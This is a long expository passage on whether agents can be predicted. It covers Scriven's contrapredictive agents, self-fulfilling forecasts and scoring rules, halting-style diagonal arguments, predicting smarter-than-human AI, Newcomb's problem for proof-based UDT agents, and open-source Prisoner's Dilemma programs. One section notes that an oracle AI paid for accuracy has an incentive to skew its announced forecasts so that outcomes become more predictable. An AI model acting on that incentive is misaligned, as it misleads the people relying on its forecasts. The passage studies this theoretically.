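The forecaster can succeed if the agent is mistaken about what the forecaster knows. Scriven advises a forecaster with secret information to save it until a lot is at stake. An agent that discovers that the forecaster has predicted its choices will revise its opinion of what the forecaster knows, or start choosing at random.

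If an agent chooses at random among n options, the forecaster has only a 1 in n chance of being right, so a contrapredictive agent also has a reason to look for more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, the defenders have a 75% chance of stopping a missile attack if they concentrate their defences on the right city. If the enemy chooses at random between two cities, the defenders' chance of success is 37.5%. If the enemy adds three more cities to the random choice, it falls to 15%.

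### Whether both can finish the calculation

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven's argument needs both the forecaster and the agent to finish their calculations. If the forecaster can't finish, the failure only shows that this forecaster lacked the computing power. If the agent can't finish, it never learns the forecast and can't deliberately go against it.

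How much calculation the forecaster and the agent each need depends on how much the other does. The forecaster has to follow the agent's reasoning, which includes the agent's attempt to reproduce the forecast. Suppose that following a calculation always takes ten more steps than the calculation itself. If the agent can do 100 steps, the forecaster needs 110. If the forecaster can do 110, the agent needs 120 to reproduce the forecast. At least one of them will always have too few steps, however many each has.

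Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both could have enough the "Compatibility Premise". It would be true if each side had a suitable shortcut. For example, if each could follow the other's calculation in ten steps plus half that calculation's length, 20 steps each would be enough. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the premise, and they think a good reason to reject it is that it leads to Scriven's conclusion.

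They think the premise is easy to accept by accident. For any given agent, some forecaster could do enough calculation to predict it, and for any given forecaster, some agent could do enough to avoid prediction. It doesn't follow that an agent and a forecaster can both do enough against each other, although combining the two claims can make it seem so. Scriven wanted to show that there could be an agent that no forecaster could predict. Without the premise, his argument shows only that for every forecaster there could be some agent that it fails to predict.

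Scriven could instead imagine an agent with no limit on its calculation, which waits to choose until it has either reproduced the forecast or found that the forecaster can't finish. Lewis and Richardson reply that if an agent could be unlimited, so could a forecaster. If either one finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

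This seems to deserve more weight than Scriven's proof when the agent has to work out the forecast for itself. It doesn't help a forecaster who reveals the forecast, because then the agent has almost nothing to calculate.

### Correct forecasts that the forecaster can't reveal

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a prediction of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. Such a box would be easy to build. Deterministic laws, together with the complete state of the universe at some past moment, allow only one future. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a forecaster that knows them and that past state, and can calculate without limit, should be able to predict everything. Yet any prediction it gives the box will be wrong.

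Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It is logically impossible for the forecaster to make a correct prediction, the box to receive it and the box to work properly, though any two of these can hold together. Better measurements wouldn't help the forecaster. Dorst notes that one could design the box to turn on the green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so that a small error about the lever's position wouldn't matter.

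An observer outside the universe could predict the box's light without difficulty. Suppose the forecaster prints "red" whenever it can't find an answer that will remain correct. The observer can work out that the forecaster will print "red" and that the box will then turn on its green light. Dorst credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with emphasising that the forecaster's prediction is a physical event that the box can respond to. The outside observer's prediction isn't part of the universe, so the box can't respond to it.

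A forecaster inside the universe can know what will happen. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that the forecaster can store the correct prediction in its memory, which is also a physical event, but can't reveal it to the agent without making it false. So even if determinism guarantees that there is a fact about what an agent will do, anyone who knows that fact may be unable to tell the agent.

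Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox arises from undecidability, the fact that no computation can settle certain questions. Rummens agrees that undecidability is essential to an example Gijsbers constructed, but denies that it explains every case. The box with two lights supports Rummens, because anyone who knows what the forecaster will print can say which light will come on.

The encyclopedia article *self prediction* gives a practical solution, which is to put the forecaster in a dungeon or on a distant planet, where it can't communicate with the agent. But a forecaster that acts on its prediction may reveal it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully.

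### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster who has to announce a forecast can try to include the agent's reaction in it. Suppose that announcing a probability p that the agent will perform some act leads it to perform the act with probability f(p). The announced forecast is correct if

p = f(p)

A forecast that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after the agent has responded to it.

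Take an agent that becomes less likely to act the more people expect it to, with

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the forecaster announces a probability p, the agent in this example acts with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. Announcing 80% therefore lowers the probability to 0.32, and announcing 32% instead raises it to 0.608. The forecast matches the agent's actual probability of acting when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5.

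Repeatedly correcting the forecast would also have led to 0.5 here. The corrected values are 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and 0.539, each closer to 0.5 than the last. They converge because changing the forecast always changes the agent's probability by a smaller amount. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that such a reaction has exactly one fixed point. If f(p) were 1 − p, the corrections would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, even though 0.5 would still be a correct forecast.

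In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon used this idea to show that social scientists can sometimes publish correct predictions about people who will react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani considered forecasts of a market price, and Simon considered election polls. Both proofs used Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point if the quantities are bounded and the reaction is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

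The proof for a single probability is simple, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents Simon's version as a drawing. It plots f(p) against p on a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, with a diagonal where f(p) = p. Since f(0) is at least 0, the curve starts on or above the diagonal, and since f(1) is at most 1, it ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal, and the meeting point is a fixed point.

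The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose the agent in the example ignores the forecast half the time, and acts with probability 0.8 when it does. Its reaction becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast rises from 50% to about 62%. A forecaster who assumed that the agent never ignored the forecast would announce 50%, and the agent would act 65% of the time.

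### When the reaction has a jump

Suppose an agent always does whatever is forecast to be less likely, so it acts if the announced probability of its acting is below 0.5 and doesn't act otherwise. Then no forecast is correct. The proof fails here because f jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5, so its graph never meets the diagonal.

If the agent instead tossed a fair coin on hearing exactly 50%, that forecast would be correct. It would also be correct if we replaced the jump with a very steep slope, so that f fell smoothly from 1 to 0 between p = 0.49 and p = 0.51, with a fixed point at 0.5. Continuity can therefore guarantee a correct forecast, but that forecast may be uninformative, as it is here, where both acts are equally likely.

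Scriven thought that elections could easily have such jumps, because at 50% a forecast changes from predicting one winner to predicting the other. Suppose a candidate has the support of 52% of voters in a two-way race, but will lose four percentage points if a poll predicts that he will win. The candidate then gets 48% if the pollster announces any figure above 50%, and 52% if the pollster announces 50% or less, so no announced figure can be correct. If the candidate would lose only one percentage point, the pollster could correctly announce 51%.

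Economists have also found cases in which no correct forecast exists. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that accurate prediction is always possible and can be done efficiently, however the predictions influence events. It uses a different standard, outcome indistinguishability. Roughly, predictions meet this standard if a set of statistical tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. A forecaster could do fairly well by such a standard even against the agent that does the less expected act. If the forecaster alternates between announcing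 49.9% and 50.1%, the agent acts every other time. Over many choices the forecasts average 50% and the agent acts half the time, although each forecast was far from the agent's actual probability of acting, which was 1 or 0. Perdomo adds that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

### More than one correct forecast

Some reactions have several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. In a bank run, the depositors are trackers. Let p be the announced share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose that the share who do so is

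f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 would each be correct if announced. Nobody withdraws if the forecaster announces 0, and everybody does if the forecaster announces 1. Even a forecaster who insists on accuracy therefore influences the outcome by choosing which of the three to announce.

The fixed point at 0.5 is also unstable. If the forecaster announces 60%, about 65% of depositors withdraw. If the forecaster then corrects the prediction to 65%, even more withdraw, and further corrections approach 100%.

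The agent may be able to choose which forecasts are fixed points. Suppose a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem announces its forecast, and makes only forecasts that remain correct after the agent hears them. If a UDT agent planned to do whatever the predictor announced, either forecast would be correct, and the predictor's choice between them would decide whether the agent got $1,000,000 or $1,000. If the agent instead planned to take one box whatever it heard, only the forecast of one-boxing would be correct, so it would be certain to get the $1,000,000. It loses no money by planning to one-box even after a forecast of two-boxing, because it never hears that forecast. A UDT agent that knows how the predictor works will therefore adopt this plan.

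Paying the forecaster for accuracy can make things worse. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* describes events that drift towards whatever the forecaster announces. Let an agent have a 60% chance of acting if nobody influences it, and let the announcement move it halfway towards the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6. Suppose the forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. For forecasts that have no influence, this penalty rewards honesty. Here, announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of

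0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If the forecaster announces 100%, the agent acts with probability 0.8, and the expected penalty is only 0.2. The forecaster does better by overstating the probability, because this makes the agent more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss the same incentive in an oracle AI, a system that makes predictions that may influence the world.

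### Programs that consult their own predictor

If the agent is a program, it may be able to run the predictor itself. Suppose somebody claims to have written a universal predictor, PREDICT, which takes the code of any program and the input to that program, and always correctly says what the program will do. We can then write an agent for Newcomb's problem that works as follows:

1. Run PREDICT on the agent's own code and the present input.
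2. If the answer is "one box", take both boxes.
3. If the answer is "both boxes", take one box.

Any answer PREDICT gives about this agent is wrong, and if it never answers, it has failed to make a prediction, so it isn't a universal predictor.

This is a version of the diagonal argument that Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. *Physical unknowables* sets out the argument for a program that consults a supposed halting predictor about its own code. The program enters an infinite loop if the predictor predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if the predictor predicts that it will run for ever. The general prediction problem is therefore unsolvable for any deterministic system capable of universal computation, meaning one that can run any program.

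The argument rules out a single program that gives a correct answer for every program and every input. It doesn't show that any particular agent is unpredictable. If PREDICT outputs "one box" for the agent above, a different predictor that outputs "both boxes" for it is correct. We could write another agent to defeat the second predictor, but we would need a new one for each predictor. Lewis and Richardson made the same distinction about Scriven's forecasters.

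A predictor can also avoid the argument by covering only some programs. Suppose it predicts only agents that finish within 1,000 steps, by running each one and reporting the result. The predictor itself takes more than 1,000 steps in the longest cases, so an agent that ran it on itself and then did the opposite would take too long to be covered. More generally, according to Ord and Kieu's *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which here means running its own predictor on itself and reversing the answer. Machines of one type may still be able to predict machines of another.

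Hiding PREDICT's code can also help a forecaster who only needs to predict one particular agent. If that agent can't obtain the code, reproduce the calculation or learn the answer, it can't deliberately do the opposite of the prediction, so the forecaster can still be right. Secrecy doesn't make PREDICT universal, because the program that defeats it still exists mathematically.

A forecaster can also make conditional predictions. For the contrary agent, a correct one is "If it hears 'one box', it will take both, and if it hears 'both boxes', it will take one." The box with two lights is predictable in the same way, since anyone can say which light it will turn on for each input. A conditional prediction leaves out what the forecaster will announce, so the agent can't make it false by doing the opposite of what it hears. The agent could make it false only by changing how it responds to announcements,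 for instance after learning of the conditional prediction.

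## Predicting an agent with more computing power

An agent can be hard to predict because it can calculate more than the forecaster can, even if it never hears the forecast and doesn't care whether anyone foresees its choice. Someone who knows that a chess program always plays the move it rates most likely to win knows the program's goal and its decision rule. But they can't predict its next move unless they can search as many positions as it does.

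### Moves and results

The IBM chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. An ordinary player facing it could have been almost certain of losing without knowing how. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky writes that when a program is better than us at something, we normally become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. He named this kind of uncertainty after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

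Yudkowsky argues that anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did. But they still knew that it would try to win.

Suppose a novice has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, and gives each a probability of 5%. Yudkowsky imagines a second player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. The novice has the same forecast for each player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. The forecast of the result must therefore come from knowing how Deep Blue selects its moves, rather than from the forecasts of single moves.

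If Deep Blue makes a move that the novice thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the novice realized, so the novice should expect to lose sooner, but the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Predicting the result is only safe if the forecaster knows roughly what the agent can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but does know that it won't knock over the board. A forecaster can't rule out actions in this way when the agent may know facts the forecaster doesn't and can act on them in ways the forecaster hasn't thought of.

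### Whether a smarter agent must be unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

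At most, this shows that a person can't predict all of the system's decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that we can often foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. He also quotes people who think we could predict much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if several superintelligent agents were competing, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, and that if we knew what such agents value, we would know roughly what world they would create. Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities.

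The proof also has trouble with problems easy enough for the forecaster to solve. Almost everybody learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence can't play it any better than we can. We can predict that two perfect players will draw, although we may not know which of several equally good moves they will choose. The research group AI Impacts contrasts tic-tac-toe with chess, where skill makes a large difference, and with pinball, which it treats as too difficult for any intelligent being to play very well. We can't even forecast success at pinball, because extra intelligence isn't enough to control the ball.

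Many decision problems are simple enough that a forecaster can predict what an agent with far more computing power will do. For example, a CDT agent that is certain it isn't a simulation takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, however capable it is. The forecast fails only if the agent finds an option or a relevant fact that the forecaster overlooked, which is more likely when the agent is very capable.

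Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts its version of the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to forecasters working "without machine aid". A reader objects there that a person could in principle do Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. The obstacle is time, since this would take far too long to be useful in a game. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program and an equally fast computer can predict every move it makes without being good at chess.

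An agent can use its computing power to hide its choice from weaker forecasters. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each can read the other's code and has 100 million steps in which to choose. Each could start with some number, scramble it repeatedly until its time has nearly run out, and use the result to pick a move. If the scrambling has no shortcut, neither program can work out the other's move in time to respond. Both programs are deterministic, so an opponent with a billion steps could beat either of them every time.

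An agent may also want forecasters to understand it. If a chess program announced its next move, anybody could predict that move by using the program's calculation, without being able to match it. Yampolskiy's inference that whoever predicts an agent's decision must be as smart as the agent fails in such a case. Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly make his later payment just as easy to predict. For some agents, though, having more computing power makes it hard to be understood in this way.

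### How extra power can cost an agent $999,000

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev wrote about a version of Newcomb's problem that he credited to Gary Drescher, who also devised the version with transparent boxes. It has become known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent in detail, and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor completely. Things then go as follows:

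1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted. Whatever the answer is, the agent now gives it a probability of 1.
2. That probability stays at 1 whichever act the agent considers. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes.
3. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything. It knows that the agent uses UDT and will simulate it, so it predicts two-boxing.
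4. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows a prediction of two-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A UDT agent too weak to run the simulation would still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would take one box, the predictor would foresee this, and the agent would get $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

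The problem is consistent even though it treats the prediction as fixed in step 1 and as accurate in step 3, because the predictor says that the agent will take both boxes and the agent does. The trouble is that the agent no longer sees any connection between its action and the prediction.

UDT was supposed to protect agents from this, as it does when the boxes are transparent. But in the new problem, the agent learns about the opaque box by calculating. Under UDT as usually formulated, an agent chooses before consulting its observations, but it may first draw conclusions from the facts it started with. A version that also ignored those conclusions would be "logically updateless", and nobody has a satisfactory definition of one.

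A powerful agent could decide not to run the simulation, and it would then do as well as the weaker agent if the predictor could foresee this. But it is hard to write a decision procedure that refrains from simulating in the right cases. For example, an agent playing rock-paper-scissors should simulate its opponent if it can, because knowing the opponent's move lets it win, but an agent facing Newcomb's predictor should not simulate the predictor, at least until it has chosen.

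### Agents that search for proofs

It is easier to see where the reasoning goes wrong in an agent whose reasoning we can follow line by line. Slepnev proposed modelling a UDT agent as a program that has its own code and the code of its world, and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action A, I get payoff U". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, we can write the world as a program that runs the agent's code twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Both runs must have the same output. Two statements therefore follow from the world's code, whatever the agent is going to do:

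- If the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.

An agent that proves these two statements takes one box, but other statements of the same form may also be provable. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So if the agent is going to take both boxes, "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" is true. If the agent proves this statement first, it compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes, which makes the statement true. The agent has proved nothing false, but it gets $999,000 less than it would have by taking one box.

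Proofs like this are called spurious. Because of them, a forecaster may need to know the order in which the agent looks for proofs, even if the forecaster already knows the agent's decision theory and knows that it never makes a mistake in logic.

The danger is greatest if the agent can deduce its own choice before making it. Once it has proved that it will take both boxes, it can prove that taking one box would lead to any payoff. People don't have this problem because they aren't limited to the logician's "if". The woman in Hieronymi's example can be certain that she will adopt a child and still think sensibly about what would happen if she didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT faces a similar problem. Schwarz notes that they seem to assume an FDT agent is certain that it follows FDT, and continues to hold this fixed while supposing that FDT recommends something else.

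### The diagonal step

Vladimir Nesov found a way to stop a proof-based agent from deducing its choice too early. Before considering its options, the agent spends a fixed number of steps searching for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The program that defeats PREDICT by doing the opposite of PREDICT's output uses the same trick, but here the agent applies it to its own reasoning.

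If the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to do this, so its behaviour doesn't become erratic. If the agent found a proof that it won't take one box, it would take one box, and the system would have proved something false. So the agent can't find such a proof during the search.

Nesov calls this the finite diagonal step, and it also removes the spurious proofs. Let L be a length that covers the proofs of the two intended statements. Then:

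1. Suppose there were also a proof, no longer than L, that the agent gets $0 if it takes one box.
2. The agent can't get both $0 and $1,000,000. Putting this proof together with the intended one therefore gives a proof that the agent doesn't take one box. It is only a few lines longer than 2L.
3. If the agent's first search covers proofs of that length, the agent finds this one and immediately takes one box.
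4. The proof system has then proved something false, which contradicts its soundness.

So there is no such spurious proof. The agent goes on to find the intended statements, and takes one box.

The agent's programmer has to know L to make the search long enough. Nesov also described a version that doesn't need L, but it requires an imaginary device that can instantly determine whether a statement has a proof of any length. In both versions the agent hides its choice only from itself. An outsider who trusts the agent's proof system can use the argument above to predict that the agent will take one box.

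### Two proof systems

The diagonal step handles the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's code. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* considers a predictor and an agent that both search for proofs but differ in strength. It uses two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA), which is about whole numbers, and the much stronger ZFC, which is about sets. ZFC proves that PA is sound, but PA can't prove that ZFC is. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and does the first act for which it finds such a proof.

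In this version, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor. The predictor searches the proofs in PA and fills the box if it finds one that the agent will take one box. The agent searches the proofs in ZFC up to some large maximum length. ZFC proves that anything PA proves about the agent is true. It also proves that PA can establish whatever the agent does, by following the agent's finite calculation to the end. The agent can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that any act yields $1,001,000. It finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor also proves that the agent will take one box, so it fills the box.

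If the axioms are swapped, the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to the maximum length, and the agent searches through proofs in PA for long enough to follow the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the predictor has left the box empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

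The two agents use the same rule, and both predictors are right. One agent gets $1,000,000 because it can prove that the prediction will match its choice, while the other can prove only what the prediction is.

### Deciding before finding out

Nesov suggested that a powerful agent could avoid the trap by deliberately not learning the prediction too soon. His predictor uses its limited power to look for a proof that the agent will take one box, and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. A prediction of one-boxing must therefore be right.

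The agent adds another diagonal step, in which it spends up to M steps checking whether it can deduce that the predictor will predict one-boxing. If it can, it takes both boxes. This would make the predictor wrong, but the predictor has a proof of its prediction, so the agent can't deduce that prediction within M steps. The agent can still prove conditional statements such as "if I take one box, the predictor will have predicted it", which is enough for it to choose one-boxing. It chooses early, without simulating the predictor, and M is tiny compared with the number of steps it could have run. Because the agent used so little of its computing power, a weak predictor may be able to follow its reasoning to the end.

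Nesov offered this as a sketch. He argued that the two sides "seem to regain an equal footing", but he did not prove that the predictor will always find the proof it needs. A forecaster who knows that an agent was built this way should lean towards predicting that it will one-box, but would want to check that the predictor can complete its search.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent decide early in a different way. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Let n be the total amount of thinking the agent will do. It first thinks for a much shorter time f(n), for example log n. With the rough beliefs it has by then, it selects the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that determines how the agent will use everything it has worked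 out by time n. The agent then finishes thinking and does what the policy tells it to do.

Suppose the agent can take 1,000,000 steps and the predictor 1,000. If f(n) = log₂ n, the agent selects its policy after about 20 steps, before it can know what the predictor will conclude. The predictor can repeat those 20 steps and see which policy the agent selected. As far as the agent can tell, then, the prediction still depends on its policy, so the agent selects one-boxing. It can later work out that the box is full, but by then its policy is already to take one box. If it had waited until step 2,000 to select a policy, it would have known the prediction and taken both boxes.

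The agent's policy also depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent takes one box with a probability just above 95%, so that it sometimes gets the extra $1,000. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence in one-boxing, the agent always takes one box.

### When to stop thinking

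No real logical inductor would have sensible beliefs after 20 steps. The agent has to think long enough to understand its problem, but not so long that it learns what it would be better off not knowing. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f.

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin toss with whether a distant digit of π is even. The agent will agree to pay $100 if it selects its policy before it can compute the digit. With a slower-growing f, the agent will also agree to pay when the digit is easier to compute. But it then takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies, and has to take crazier possibilities seriously while it selects them.

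Whether an agent chooses its policy too late also depends on what it knows at the start. In another example, an agent's creator examines its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. If it chooses its policy before working out that it exists, it plants them. But if the creator included facts about the agent or its sensory data in its initial knowledge, the agent can infer at once that it exists, and this argument for planting flowers no longer works.

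In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use a still earlier stage of its thinking, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). Martín Soto answered that adding stages better protects the agent from learning things too soon, but also gives more influence to its silliest early beliefs. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because to know which information to ignore, an agent must either have already thought about that information or have been lucky in its initial beliefs. abramdemski would prefer to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. This may be useful to someone designing an agent, but a forecaster has to find out which f the agent actually uses, since two agents with the same theory and computer can choose differently if one settles its policy a little later.

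Another problem probably can't be solved by stopping earlier. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10. The agent occasionally acts at random to learn about its options, and if it crosses as one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Crossing deliberately is therefore safe. But abramdemski sketches an argument, using Löb's theorem about what a proof system can conclude from its own proofs, that the agent will eventually prove that crossing is worth 0, however slowly f grows. It will then stay put except when experimenting. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and abramdemski agreed that it needed checking.

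### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

All these repairs assume that the powerful agent is wrong to take both boxes. One can argue that it isn't, because by the time it chooses, it has worked out what the opaque box contains, and leaving $1,000 behind won't change that. A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* points out that the two-boxing agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent may be right not to rely on the prediction matching its choice. The commenter still worries that the agent proves one-boxing would get it $0, instead of proving that it would get $1,000,000.

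The reply is most convincing when the predictor's guess doesn't depend on the agent. Suppose the agent plays twice. The predictor makes the same first guess for every agent, then guesses that the agent will repeat its first choice. Taking one box in the first game costs the agent $1,000 now and gains it $1,000,000 in the second. If the agent values money in the second game at less than a thousandth of money in the first, it should take both boxes in the first game.

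If the predictor has the agent's code and gets even the first game right, the agent's impatience no longer justifies two-boxing, because an agent that could be relied on to settle early on one-boxing would get $1,000,000 in that game. A defender of two-boxing may ask how the agent could know that the predictor is this good. If the agent has to learn this from experience, it will have met many such predictors by the time it is sure, and will have learned that one-boxing pays. An agent with so much more computing power could always do the opposite of what the predictor expects, as the defender can also point out, but an agent that only wants money has no reason to do so, and the predictor has no reason to expect it.

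The agent might also learn when to decide early. It could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on small, randomly chosen problems in which two programs exchange code and then play. If agents that commit quickly do better in these, it can commit quickly in the real problem, while a slower predictor can still follow it. If it notices the pattern only after it has worked out the prediction, taking both boxes is probably the best it can do.

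## Reading the agent's program by simulation or proof

A forecaster is most likely to predict an agent correctly when the agent is a program whose code is available. The code determines how the agent breaks ties, how long it runs and in what order it searches for proofs. The forecaster can run the program on the input it will receive, or prove something about what it will do.

Suppose a program calculates the trillionth digit of π, ignores the result and cooperates. Running it would take a long time, but anyone who reads the last line can prove that it will cooperate. A proof can also cover every possible input, not just the one used in a run. But some programs have no shortcut, such as those that scramble a number for 100 million steps to choose a move in rock-paper-scissors. The forecaster then has to do the whole calculation, and the record of that run is a proof of what the program does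 on that input.

Both methods become harder in an open-source game, where programs can read each other's code before acting. One example is an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 1. The simplest players are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects.

### Running the opponent

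A program could run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do, and then take the same action. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that two programs of this kind get into an infinite regress when they play each other, because each has to finish running the other before it can act. If each program has a time limit, both run out of time and take whatever action their code specifies for that case.

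Caspar Oesterheld found a way to stop the regress with a program called the ε-grounded Fair Bot, where ε is a small probability. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the program.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent on this program's code and copy its action.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation stops at once with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the chain of simulations contains ten programs on average and has about a 0.5% chance of being longer than fifty. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate with probability 1. A forecaster can work this out without running either program. But the program also cooperates with DefectBot a tenth of the time.

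### DUPOC and CUPOD

A program can also look for a proof about its opponent. A formal proof is a string of characters that a computer can check step by step against fixed rules, for instance those of Peano arithmetic (PA). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs that search for such proofs. DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works as follows:

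1. Go through every string of up to k characters, looking for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with this program.
2. If there is one, cooperate.
3. If there isn't, defect.

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof of up to k characters that the opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

The limit k can change the outcome even against a very simple opponent. CUPOD with a limit of 10 cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

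If the proof system is sound, a forecaster can rule out one outcome for each program. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector. CUPOD defects only after finding a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a cooperator.

Running DUPOC to see what it does is impractical unless its limit is tiny, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. Critch and colleagues note that real theorem provers search far more efficiently. A search that happened to start with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second. The order of the search doesn't affect what DUPOC finally does, which depends only on whether a proof of up to k characters exists, so the forecaster needs to find out whether one does.

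### Two copies

What does DUPOC do against a copy of itself, if k is very large? It will cooperate if it finds a proof that its copy cooperates, and its copy will cooperate if it finds a proof that DUPOC cooperates. Critch and colleagues describe three tempting arguments, all of which imply that the search will fail:

- One might try to work up from smaller limits, in the way one solves a repeated game by starting from the last round. But DUPOC with limit k looks for proofs about a program with the same limit, so there is nothing smaller to start from. If the question is this hard, presumably no short proof can answer it.
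- Both answers seem consistent. If there is a proof, both programs cooperate, as it says they will. If there is no proof, both defect. Since nothing seems to favour either answer, presumably neither has a proof.
- To prove that one program cooperates, we would have to prove that it finds a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. Such a proof would be infinitely long.

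If the search fails, two DUPOCs defect. By the same arguments, two CUPODs cooperate.

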